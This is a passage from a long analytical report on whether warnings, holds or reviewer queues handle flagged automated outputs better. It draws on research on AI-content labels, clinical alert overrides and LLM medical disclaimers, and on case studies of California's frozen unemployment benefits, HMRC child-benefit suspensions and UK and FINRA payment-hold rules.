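Warning labels make people a little more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a warning label. The labels lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 would move someone with average belief to about the 40th percentile.

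The labels had a smaller effect on sharing. Across all labels, participants' stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by only 0.04 and 0.07, too little to distinguish from no effect. People also share posts because they are funny or personally relevant, so doubting a post doesn't always stop them from passing it on.

Labels can also affect posts that don't carry them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 5,271 people to rate 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with a control group, these participants rated the labelled headlines as somewhat less accurate, but they rated the unlabelled headlines, including the other six false ones, as more accurate.

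This can be a reasonable inference. Let *p* be the share of headlines that a reader expects to be true, and *c* the share of false headlines that the reader thinks fact-checkers have labelled. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

A reader who expects half of all headlines to be true, and thinks fact-checkers have labelled 40% of the false ones, should give an unlabelled headline a 62.5% chance of being true. But if fact-checkers have labelled only 5% of the false ones, the right figure is about 51%, and the reader trusts the headline too much because they overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered.

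In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, Pennycook's team found the same pattern in decisions about what to share. The pattern disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when true headlines carried a "TRUE" label, because participants could tell that an unlabelled headline had not been checked. A pipeline could mark the outputs that a person has approved. This would add little work for false positives, which reviewers have to examine anyway.

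A label can also lead people to doubt things that are true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they illustrated, whether the claims were true or false. Participants also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They used the labels to judge the claims, although the labels only described where the images came from.

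These participants all knew they were in a study. Mock platforms can record clicks and shares instead of intentions, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that they still lack the scale and social setting of a real platform. Evidence from real use is less encouraging. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that warning labels on Twitter had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although well-explained or contextual warnings could reduce interaction.

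### Alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about orders that may be dangerous, and doctors can usually override the alert. Studies of these alerts record what people did at work, which makes them more realistic than surveys, but they rarely include a comparison group without alerts.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, or 78.2%. The researchers examined the records for 289 of these overrides and judged 29.4% appropriate, often because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily. If those 289 were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 2,270 alerts. They didn't override the other 899, which may have spared some patients a harmful prescription.

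*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* suggests that doctors elsewhere have good reason to override many medication alerts. The software in that study produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, about one for every ten. Reviewers examined 382 alerts and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of all alerts that were relevant was probably higher.

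A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software is producing bad ones. A hospital has to review a sample of overrides to find out which. If the alerts are mostly irrelevant, training doctors to take them more seriously will waste their time, and the hospital should remove some alerts instead.

### Test results that patients see before their doctors

US patients now often receive test results that no clinician has interpreted for them. Many hospitals used to delay upsetting or easily misunderstood results, such as HIV tests and biopsies that might show cancer, so that a doctor could explain them. Since 5 April 2021, rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have required hospitals to give patients nearly all results electronically, without delay, on request. The US health department indicated that a broad policy of delaying results would probably count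 as illegal "information blocking", even if the doctor had not yet seen the results.

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers at four academic medical centres. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted results immediately, even if their clinician had not reviewed them. Only 7.5% said seeing a result had made them more worried, including 16.5% of people whose results were not clearly normal and 5.0% of those with normal results. Even so, 95.3% of people with abnormal results wanted immediate release.

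*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey at one of the same centres, found similar preferences. Of its 13,898 patients, 4.6% felt more anxious after viewing their results, but about four in five of these still planned to look at future results immediately. Abnormal results in general had no clear link with increased anxiety, but tests that could diagnose cancer did. The surveys may disagree about abnormal results because the earlier one relied on patients' own descriptions, while the later one used medical records. Worried patients may be quicker to call a result abnormal.

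Only about one in five people answered each survey, and people who dislike patient portals may have been less likely to reply. Clinicians are less enthusiastic than patients. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results*, a review of earlier research, describes a cancer centre where up to a third of oncologists thought patients should never see results before a consultation.

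People can want a result and still not understand it. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed a national survey of 6,045 US adults with recent test results. Of these adults, 58% had seen results before hearing from a clinician, and 66% of that group said they understood them well. The share was 53% among those with low digital literacy and 77% among those with high digital literacy. People can think they understand a result when they don't, so actual understanding may be lower.

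Of the patients, 28% said anyone had offered them a choice about whether to see results before a clinician discussed them. Offering that choice is practical: in a Dutch study that *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes, most portal users chose a one-day delay, and some later shortened it. Letting patients decide seems better than delaying results for everyone or releasing them immediately to everyone, especially for a possible cancer diagnosis.

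### Do AI disclaimers work?

General disclaimers on AI answers appear to offer readers almost no protection. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave participants a one-sided article by ChatGPT that argued for cutting taxes on companies and the rich. Some also saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In this experiment with 603 participants in six groups, the disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in AI or on how much people relied on the article's claims.

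A longer passage about why AI makes mistakes lowered participants' general trust in AI, but they relied on the article about as much as before. In a second experiment with 620 people and a new article, the researchers told some participants that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading, and outlined the main criticisms. This correction reduced their reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations. When participants received both the passage about AI and the correction, the article no longer had a detectable influence.

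Nobody can write such a correction until a reviewer has found the error. Before then, the pipeline can only give the reason for the flag. That may still be useful if the reason is specific, such as a reference that doesn't match any published paper.

Smaller studies of disclaimers add little. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 imaginary medical conversations with a chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion, but the study did not vary them independently of the advice. It does show that errors can be hard to notice, as 36% of participants thought inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance was accurate. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested disclaimers in different positions on 52 people and found no significant difference. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated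 its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the ratings probably did not measure influence well.

Statements of confidence can make matters worse. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people who answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer:

| What participants saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Own confidence before | Own confidence after |
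|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Both groups became more accurate by similar amounts, but the group that saw the model's confidence was overconfident by nearly 15 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the other group. A confidence score is useful as a warning only if it is low when the model is likely to be wrong.

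A warning's effect also depends on how it displays uncertainty. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on relations within the answer made them less likely to follow links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the display as a replacement for checking.

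### Do models still give disclaimers?

Many models' answers to medical questions now rarely include a disclaimer that the model isn't a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions. Explicit disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers to 0.97%, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

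Models still commonly advise people to seek professional help. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) examined 908 answers from four models and found that 97% recommended medical help in some form, with stronger advice for urgent cases. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. About 85% advised seeing a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified. Disclaimer rates varied widely between models, with 21 models including one in fewer than 2% of answers and one model including it in 91%.

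The two studies used different questions and counted disclaimers differently, so the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have become more common again. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mental health answers. For the same model, Flathers and colleagues found them in between 4% and 24%, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient.

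Since general disclaimers have little measurable effect, losing them probably matters less than whether the answer is accurate and tells people when to get help. But cautious answers can leave out useful information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about treatment, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. A patient who gets an answer that omits the drug may not know to ask a doctor about it.

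### What makes people heed a warning?

Designers often try to improve warnings by making them rarer or more specific, recommending an action, or making the recipient pause. The evidence for these methods is uneven.

There is fairly good reason to keep warnings rare. In the study of kidney-related alerts, doctors who received 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. The second group may have included specialists with better reasons to override, so the number of alerts may not explain the whole difference. But in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Even rare alerts don't guarantee attention, since the doctors who received few still overrode most of them.

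Specific warnings also seem to help. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labeling an image "manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for labeling it AI-generated. Spearing and colleagues found that the correction worked and the general disclaimer did not, though they tested the two on different articles. Detail about the likely error seems more useful than detail about the model's confidence.

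The argument for recommending an action in a warning relies more on common sense than on experiments. If a comment on a haemolysed sample suggests a new blood test, the doctor knows what to do next. ChatGPT's disclaimer also recommends an action, but "check important info" doesn't tell the reader what to check or how. The studies of medical chatbots count how often models tell people to see a doctor, but they don't measure how often people follow that advice.

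A forced pause makes the recipient do something harder than click a button, such as retype an order's value or write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reported that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. But adding 20 seconds to each of the 39,286 medication alerts would have taken up about 218 hours of doctors' time over eleven months, mostly for little benefit if few of the alerts were relevant. Pauses therefore make the most sense for rare warnings about serious harm.

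### Who carries the risk?

The best argument for warnings is that they let people see information that may matter to them. A patient may want time to take in a bad result before an appointment, or may notice something that a busy doctor has missed. Withholding the result takes away that chance and can itself cause harm, as it did for the boy with asthma whose potassium result never reached his doctor. Warnings also take little effort to add, even when the backlog grows.

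Releasing results before clinicians have reviewed them can create more work for clinicians. A study that Steitz and colleagues cite found that after the US rule on immediate release took effect, patients viewed four times as many results before hearing from a clinician and sent clinicians twice as many messages within six hours of viewing results. The clinicians who answer those messages may be the same ones whose delays early release was meant to avoid.

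A more serious objection is that warnings pass the risk to people who are less able to judge the output than the absent reviewer. In the example at the start of the report, 90 of the flagged outputs were bad and 495 were fine. Suppose a warning makes one in five recipients disregard the output, but they can't tell good outputs from bad. The warnings then prevent the use of 18 bad outputs and 99 good ones, just as holding a random fifth of the outputs would. They do better only if recipients disregard a larger share of the bad outputs than of the good ones.

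Some recipients can check a doubtful output themselves. A doctor who receives a doubtful potassium result can look at the patient's electrocardiogram, and a programmer can run a doubtful piece of code. A patient with an unexplained biopsy report usually has no comparable test, and neither do most people who read a chatbot's advice about a headache. A warning mainly shifts responsibility onto these people. The law on who is liable when AI medical advice causes harm remains unclear, according to Reis, so a disclaimer may not protect the company either.

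Warnings are fairest when recipients have chosen to get the output early and can check it or reach someone who can. They are a poor substitute for review when the output could cause serious harm and recipients have no way to get it checked.

### What a designer can assume

A designer should assume that a general disclaimer gives no protection, and decide whether to release the output as if it had no warning. A specific label on a post may reduce belief by about a quarter of a standard deviation and sharing by less. Those estimates come from surveys, and the Twitter study suggests that the effect on real behaviour could be close to zero. The experiments on AI disclaimers and confidence scores also used artificial settings, where a wrong answer had little consequence for participants.

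The figures for clinical alerts come from real prescribing. If a system produces many alerts, the safest assumption is that people will override most of them, including many that matter. The surveys on immediate test results involved patients who received real results, but they measured worry and preferences, not whether patients made worse decisions or became sicker.

Where it is safe, an organisation can better estimate its warning's effect by showing the warning to a random half of recipients and comparing what the two groups do with outputs that reviewers later reject. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of recipients who act on a bad output, it would need about 80 rejected outputs in each group.

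## When is holding worse than releasing, and how long may a hold last?

If a warning won't protect the recipient, the pipeline has to decide whether to release a contested output before someone reviews it. Simple arithmetic shows when holding is worse and whether the length of the wait matters.

### When costs build up steadily

Let *p* be the probability that the output is bad, *H* the harm a bad output does in each hour it is live, and *D* the loss from withholding a good output for an hour. Suppose a reviewer will reach the correct decision after *w* hours.

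A released output does harm only if it is bad, so the expected cost of releasing it is *pHw*. A hold costs something only if the output is good, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Dw*. Holding is cheaper if *pHw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*Dw*. The wait appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

If *p* is 0.3, *H* is 10 and *D* is 3, the expected harm is 3 an hour from releasing and 2.1 an hour from holding, so the pipeline should hold. This is true whether review takes an hour or a week, because faster review reduces both harms in the same proportion.

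The rule is equivalent to holding an output when *p* is greater than a threshold of *D* / (*D* + *H*). In the example, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23%, so holding can be right even if three in four flags are false. If releasing a bad output does 99 times as much harm per hour as delaying a good one, the threshold is 1%.

### When the harm happens at once

Some bad outputs do all their damage on release. A bank that sends money to a fraudster may never get it back, however soon someone notices. Let *h* be this one-off harm. Releasing then costs *ph* regardless of how long the review takes, while the cost of holding still grows by (1 − *p*)*D* an hour. Holding pays only if the wait is shorter than

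*ph* / ((1 − *p*)*D*).

With *p* = 0.1, *h* = 900 and *D* = 10, the expected loss is 90 from releasing and 9 an hour from holding, so holding is better if the wait is less than 10 hours. If a backlog lengthens the wait to 24 hours, the expected loss from holding rises to 216, more than twice that from releasing. A hold that made sense when the organisation introduced it can therefore become worse than releasing, even if the outputs and flags haven't changed.

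The 10-hour limit applies to the wait the pipeline expects at the start. An output already held for 10 hours may still be worth holding, because releasing it doesn't recover the loss from the delay so far. If a reviewer will decide in one more hour, holding until then adds a loss of 9 and avoids an expected loss of 90.

The decision to keep holding a case should turn on the remaining wait, which depends on how reviewers choose cases. If they work in order of arrival, a case that has waited a long time is probably near the front. If they take the most urgent first, a long wait may mean that newer cases keep overtaking the held one and that nobody will ever reach it. Time limits are much more useful when reviewers work by urgency.

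The harm from delay can also grow over time. A family may cope without a payment for a week but not after the rent is due. Suppose making a bad payment causes a loss of 100 a week, while withholding a good one causes a loss of 20 in the first week, 40 in the second and 60 in the third. If the probability *p* that the payment is bad is 0.3, the expected loss from releasing it is 30 each week, and the expected loss from holding it is 14, then 28, then 42, so the pipeline should hold the payment for two weeks and then release it.

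### When partial release is best

A pipeline can also release an output to some of its usual audience, as platforms do when they demote a post. Let *r* be the share of normal reach, from 0 for a full hold to 1 for full release. If a good output's value is proportional to its reach, the loss from limiting that reach is (1 − *p*)*D*(1 − *r*) an hour.

If harm is also proportional to reach, the total cost changes in a straight line between the two extremes, so one of them is always at least as good as anything in between. Partial release can beat both only if harm rises faster than reach. Suppose the expected harm is *pHr*², so that halving the audience cuts the harm to a quarter. The total hourly cost is then

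*pHr*² + (1 − *p*)*D*(1 − *r*).

A little more reach adds harm at a rate of 2*pHr* and saves (1 − *p*)*D* in lost value. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

*r* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (2*pH*).

With the earlier numbers (*p* = 0.3, *H* = 10 and *D* = 3), the best reach is 2.1/6, or 0.35. At that reach, the output provides 35% of its normal value but only about 12% of the harm. If the formula gives a number above 1, full release is best.

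The table compares this case with two others. In the last column, harm is proportional to the square root of reach, so reaching even a small audience causes most of the harm.

| Reach | Harm proportional to reach | Harm rises faster than reach | Harm rises more slowly than reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (hold) | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.35 | 2.42 | 1.73 | 3.14 |
| 1 (full release) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

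A false rumour that a bank is failing probably belongs in the middle column of harms, because a few worried customers can't cause a run on the bank but thousands can. Someone's home address belongs in the last column, since one hostile reader may be enough to cause harm. In that case, partial release is worse than either holding or releasing in full.

Money is a slightly different case because the value of a payment to a family isn't proportional to its size. A family that gets half its usual benefit will buy food first, so half the money may prevent much more than half the hardship. If the family turns out to be ineligible, the state loses only half as much. Paying part of a doubtful benefit can therefore be better than paying all or none of it.

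### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule adds up harms without considering who bears them. A thousand one-day delays might do less damage, and seem much fairer, if they are spread across a thousand people rather than repeatedly affecting the same fifty. An organisation should therefore check whether its flags affect some groups more often than others, even if the total harm looks acceptable.

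It also treats *p* as fixed, but people who want to get bad outputs through can change it. If a bank checks only payments above £1,000, fraudsters will send £999, and the share of small payments that are fraudulent will rise. Checking a random sample of small payments would make this tactic less reliable and help the bank notice the rise.

Often nobody knows *p* well. Suppose *H* is 10 and *D* is 3, and *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The average is 30%, so holding is better under the rule, with an expected loss of 2.1 an hour. But if the organisation first finds out which figure is right, it can release if *p* is 10%, for a loss of 1, or hold if *p* is 50%, for a loss of 1.5. The average loss falls to 1.25. It is therefore usually worth having people examine a few hundred cases before holding thousands.

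### California's frozen unemployment benefits

In 2020, California made costly mistakes both by holding unemployment payments and by releasing them. The pandemic brought millions of new claims to its Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. To pay people faster, managers removed an alert that stopped payments when the department doubted a claimant's identity. They wrongly believed that other controls would still stop these payments. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department paid about $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it later considered potentially fraudulent. It also paid $490 million on 93,000 claims before confirming the claimants' identities.

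More than half of these claims were genuine, but two-thirds of the money went to the suspect ones, at about $13,000 each compared with $5,300. On most of the suspect claims, the department paid only for backdated weeks. One claimant, whose identity it never confirmed, got almost $22,000 for the 26 weeks before the claim. The department can stop weekly payments if it finds fraud, but it loses a backdated lump sum all at once. It could have paid the current week and held the rest until it had checked the claimant's identity. Genuine claimants would have had some money for food and rent, and impostors would have got far less.

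In September 2020 the department went to the other extreme and told Bank of America, which issued the debit cards for benefits, to freeze about 344,000 accounts. News reports soon described people who couldn't pay their bills or feed their families. In October the department asked the bank to unfreeze all the accounts, although it had no analysis to support this either. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and required the department to verify each person first.

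An outside consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts to be at low risk of fraud. By 10 December, about eleven weeks after the freeze, the department had verified about 7,500 people. At that pace, verifying the low-risk group alone would have taken about two years. The department also had no central record of which accounts were frozen, so it couldn't be sure it would review them all.

The largest freeze came at the end of the year. A fraud consultant examined nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), 600,000 of these claims proved legitimate. The claimants went without benefits for several weeks while they re-established their eligibility. At the state programme's average of about $330 a week, a four-week freeze would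 have withheld about $1,320 from each claimant.

Many waited longer than four weeks. By 18 February 2021, only about 409,000 people had verified their identities, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. If the two counts cover the same claims, about 190,000 legitimate claimants were still unconfirmed roughly seven weeks after the freeze.

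The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, argues that the department could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. This would have let some fraudsters collect for another month. But the fraud consultant could have ranked the claims by risk, and the department could have stopped paying the riskiest ones at once and given the other claimants notice.

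### Suspended child benefit in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025 with less excuse, because it faced no emergency. HMRC pays child benefit, which people usually lose if they move abroad. It asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger records and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff opened enquiries and immediately suspended payments. HMRC says that people, not software, made each decision to suspend.

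The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the results of 23,794 suspensions between August and October 2025. By April 2026, they were:

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by a check of payroll records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still undecided | 628 | 3% |

HMRC suspended payments to about 14,000 families that it later cleared, and it couldn't calculate how long they waited on average. It had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. About 1,000 eligible families were therefore still waiting at the end of the year, at least two months after their payments stopped.

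HMRC could have avoided many of these suspensions with a check it already had. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain before they opened an enquiry. Experienced staff weren't available for the larger programme, so HMRC used temporary workers and moved this check to the end. A simpler payroll check later cleared 5,327 families, who need not have lost any payments.

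The travel records had known gaps. They covered flights but not ferries or trains, and included passengers who had booked a trip and then cancelled it. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Irish Republic could appear never to have returned. Travellers to most of Europe also got a 73-question form that HMRC had not tested.

HMRC justified immediate suspension by the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot, but the decision also depends on how much a delay harms an eligible family. Child benefit for one child is now £27.05 a week. Under the rule above, suspension is better with the 2025 results only if a week's delay does less than about £17 of harm to an eligible family. The threshold is about £31 with the pilot's results, where 54% of the matches proved ineligible. A family with savings might hardly notice the delay, but one that needed the money for food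 could suffer much more than £31 of harm.

Even these shares of ineligible claims are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been eligible families who missed a letter. But once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have been ineligible.

Immediate suspension also saved much less than the programme as a whole. HMRC estimated total savings of £60 million, mostly from ending ineligible claims that might have continued for years. It would have kept most of this if it had continued paying during the enquiries. If each ineligible claim was for one child and took another 17 weeks to settle, paying them all in the meantime would have cost about £4 million, some of which HMRC might have recovered. People might have replied more slowly without a suspension, but HMRC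 could have suspended only those who missed a deadline.

The families bore nearly all the cost of the delay. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Payment holds with a legal time limit

In some areas the law limits how long an organisation can hold money. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had more time to investigate suspected scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a firm must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. Being unusual is not enough to make a payment suspicious.

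The bank can then delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It may use this time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank, to decide whether to pay. If it decides on the second day, it must not wait until the fourth. If the customer trusts the fraudster, the bank can also use the delay to dissuade them from sending the money through another bank.

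US brokers can hold money much longer to protect older clients. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains the current limits in *Regulatory Notice 22-05* (2022). FINRA Rule 2165 allows a firm to hold a withdrawal or a securities transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the client. The rule covers people aged 65 or over and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. A hold can last 15 business days, or 25 if the firm's internal review supports its suspicion. The firm can add another 30 if it has reported the case to a state regulator, a state agency or a court.

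| | UK bank payments | US brokers' holds |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable client |
| Longest hold | Four business days | 55 business days, or about 11 weeks |
| Notice | To the payer, with reasons, by the end of the next business day | To the account's authorised parties and the client's trusted contact within two business days |
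| When time runs out | The bank must pay or refuse | The hold expires unless an authority or a court extends it |

Both sets of rules make exceptions to the duty to give notice. A British bank shouldn't notify a payer it suspects of taking part in the fraud, and a US broker needn't notify someone it suspects of exploiting the client.

British banks must also compensate customers for interest and charges that a delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card. The bank therefore bears some of the cost of holding a good payment, whereas HMRC largely avoided such costs. However, the bank doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, so it still has some incentive to delay too many payments.

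Under the British rules, a bank can reach the fourth day with its original suspicion but no further evidence. When firms asked during the consultation what to do in that case, the Financial Conduct Authority replied that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank can refuse a payment. In effect, a bank with no valid ground for refusal has to pay, even if it is still worried.

FINRA wants to let brokers hold money even longer. In August 2026, it asked the SEC to approve holds of up to 145 business days, or nearly seven months, when the authorities need more time. The proposal would also let brokers delay a transaction for up to 10 business days if they suspected fraud against a customer of any age (FINRA). In January, FINRA had suggested only five business days. The US Senate has also passed a bill that would let mutual funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older investors (Almazora,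 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*).

The brokers' trade body SIFMA (2026) supports the 145-day limit because firms and authorities need time to investigate. Another industry group, the American Securities Association, objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*.

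The earlier formula suggests that both sides could be right about different clients. Suppose an older client asks to withdraw $100,000, there is a 30% chance of exploitation, and money lost that way could not be recovered. If a delay costs a genuine client $200 a business day, holding is worthwhile for up to 214 business days. If the client needs the money to buy a house and a delay costs $1,000 a day, the limit falls to 43 days. The case for 145 days is therefore fairly good when the client doesn't need the money soon, but a firm should have to ask whether they do before it extends a hold.

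A longer limit also makes it easier for the authorities to take longer. If an agency has too few investigators, raising the limit from 55 to 145 days may only let its backlog grow. FINRA could reduce this risk by requiring firms to show at each extension that someone is still investigating.

### What should happen when time runs out?

The right default depends partly on who caused the delay. If a claimant had a fair chance to answer and didn't, the silence is some evidence against the claim, but a delay because reviewers haven't looked at the claim isn't evidence either way.

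Suppose 40 of 100 flagged claims are bad, and 80% of the bad claimants and 30% of the good ones don't reply. The silent group then contains 32 bad claims and 18 good ones, so the chance that a silent claim is bad rises from 40% to 64%. But if staff open none of the replies, every claimant appears silent and the chance stays at 40%.

California ignored this distinction. During the pandemic, it disqualified 3.4 million claims because it had not received or processed documents in time, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of people who called the department reached a member of staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of those decisions. As with YouTube's removals, the error rate among all 3.4 million claims may have been lower than among those appealed.

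Even when the department sends a message properly, silence is hard to interpret. In the December freeze, about 454,000 people never opened the email asking them to verify their identity. Some were probably impostors, but others may have missed the message or had no reason to reply because their benefits had already run out.

*Automatic release* prevents a shortage of reviewers from harming people indefinitely. It also makes the organisation accept the risk of its own backlog, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers. It is a good default when most flags are false and someone can reverse the harm or recover the money after a mistaken release.

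Its main weakness is that attackers can exploit the deadline. Suppose reviewers can examine 1,000 cases before time runs out, and criminals hide 1,000 thefts among 9,000 harmless payments designed to trigger the same flag. If the reviewers choose cases at random, about 900 thefts go through. Paying first and checking later can also harm honest people. California suspended some eligibility checks to pay claims faster, and the California State Auditor warned in a companion report that many people might have to repay benefits as a result.

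*Automatic rejection* is safer when one bad release could do severe and permanent damage, particularly if the sender can easily try again. It suits a command that an AI agent can replace with a safer one, or a share order that a trader can correct. It is much harder to justify when someone's only income depends on the output.

Rejection can also hide a backlog. California's legislature had required the department to report weekly how many workers it found ineligible. Through June 2021, the department reported about 705,000 denials and disqualifications but left out the 3.4 million claims it had rejected on procedural grounds, so the legislature didn't know how many people were losing benefits this way. An organisation that rejects cases when their holds expire should publish the number of these rejections separately and have someone review a random sample of them.

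*Escalation* sends an expired case to someone else, such as a senior reviewer, a regulator or a court. It makes sense when both release and rejection could do serious harm and a more expert person could settle the question. The extra 30 days under FINRA's rule work roughly this way, because a firm can use them only after reporting the case to an outside authority.

Escalation fails if the next reviewer is overloaded too. In July 2020, Bank of America sent California's benefits department a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts and asked for a review. In September it sent another list of more than 150,000. The department couldn't show the auditor that it had answered either request. An escalated case therefore needs its own deadline and a final default that applies if no one responds by then.

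HMRC now uses a different default at each stage. Since March 2026, it has continued to pay child benefit for at least a month while a claimant gathers evidence. If the claimant doesn't reply, it suspends the payments and waits another month before deciding whether to end the claim. HMRC also restored the payroll check and began with only 50 new cases a week, so it could find problems before they affected thousands of families. This is a much better design, provided that the deadline no longer applies once a claimant sends evidence. HMRC is responsible for any delay after that, and it should keep paying the family until someone has read the reply.

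## Which outputs should get scarce reviewer time?

Time limits determine what happens to cases that reviewers never reach, but an organisation can also influence which cases those are. If software flags 800 outputs a day and reviewers can examine 500, which 500 they examine will depend on some rule, even if it is only order of arrival.

### Two fixed thresholds

Under a common rule, software scores each output, for example by estimating the chance that it is bad. The software releases outputs that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above a higher one, and sends the rest to people. This makes some sense, because the software is most likely to be wrong about borderline cases. Lykouris and Weng describe the rule as existing practice in content moderation and cite *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook. *QUEST* uses queueing theory and simulation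 to study how a platform with thousands of reviewers should run its queues.

Fixed thresholds don't respond to changes in workload. Suppose reviewers get every output with a 20% to 80% chance of being bad, which is one output in twenty. On a normal day with 10,000 outputs, they get 500 cases and have time for 600. If volume doubles, they get 1,000 and the backlog grows by 400 a day. On a quiet day with 4,000 outputs, they get 200 cases and have time for 400 more, but the software still releases outputs with a 19% chance of being bad without review.

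A single score can also hide how much a review would help. In the invented example below, harm counts as positive and benefit as negative.

| Kind of post | Average harm | Best automatic decision | Expected loss that review prevents |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A: every post does 1 unit of harm | 1 | Remove | 0 |
| B: half do 12 units of harm, half bring 10 of benefit | 1 | Remove | 5 |
| C: one in ten does 30 units of harm, the rest bring 10 of benefit | −6 | Keep | 3 |

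Kinds A and B have the same score, but reviewing A is pointless because removal is always right. Removing every B post loses 10 units of benefit half the time, so a review saves 5 on average. Reviewing a C post is also worth more than reviewing an A post, even though C looks safe on average and a rule of reviewing only posts with scores near zero would skip it.

### Weighing a review against the queue

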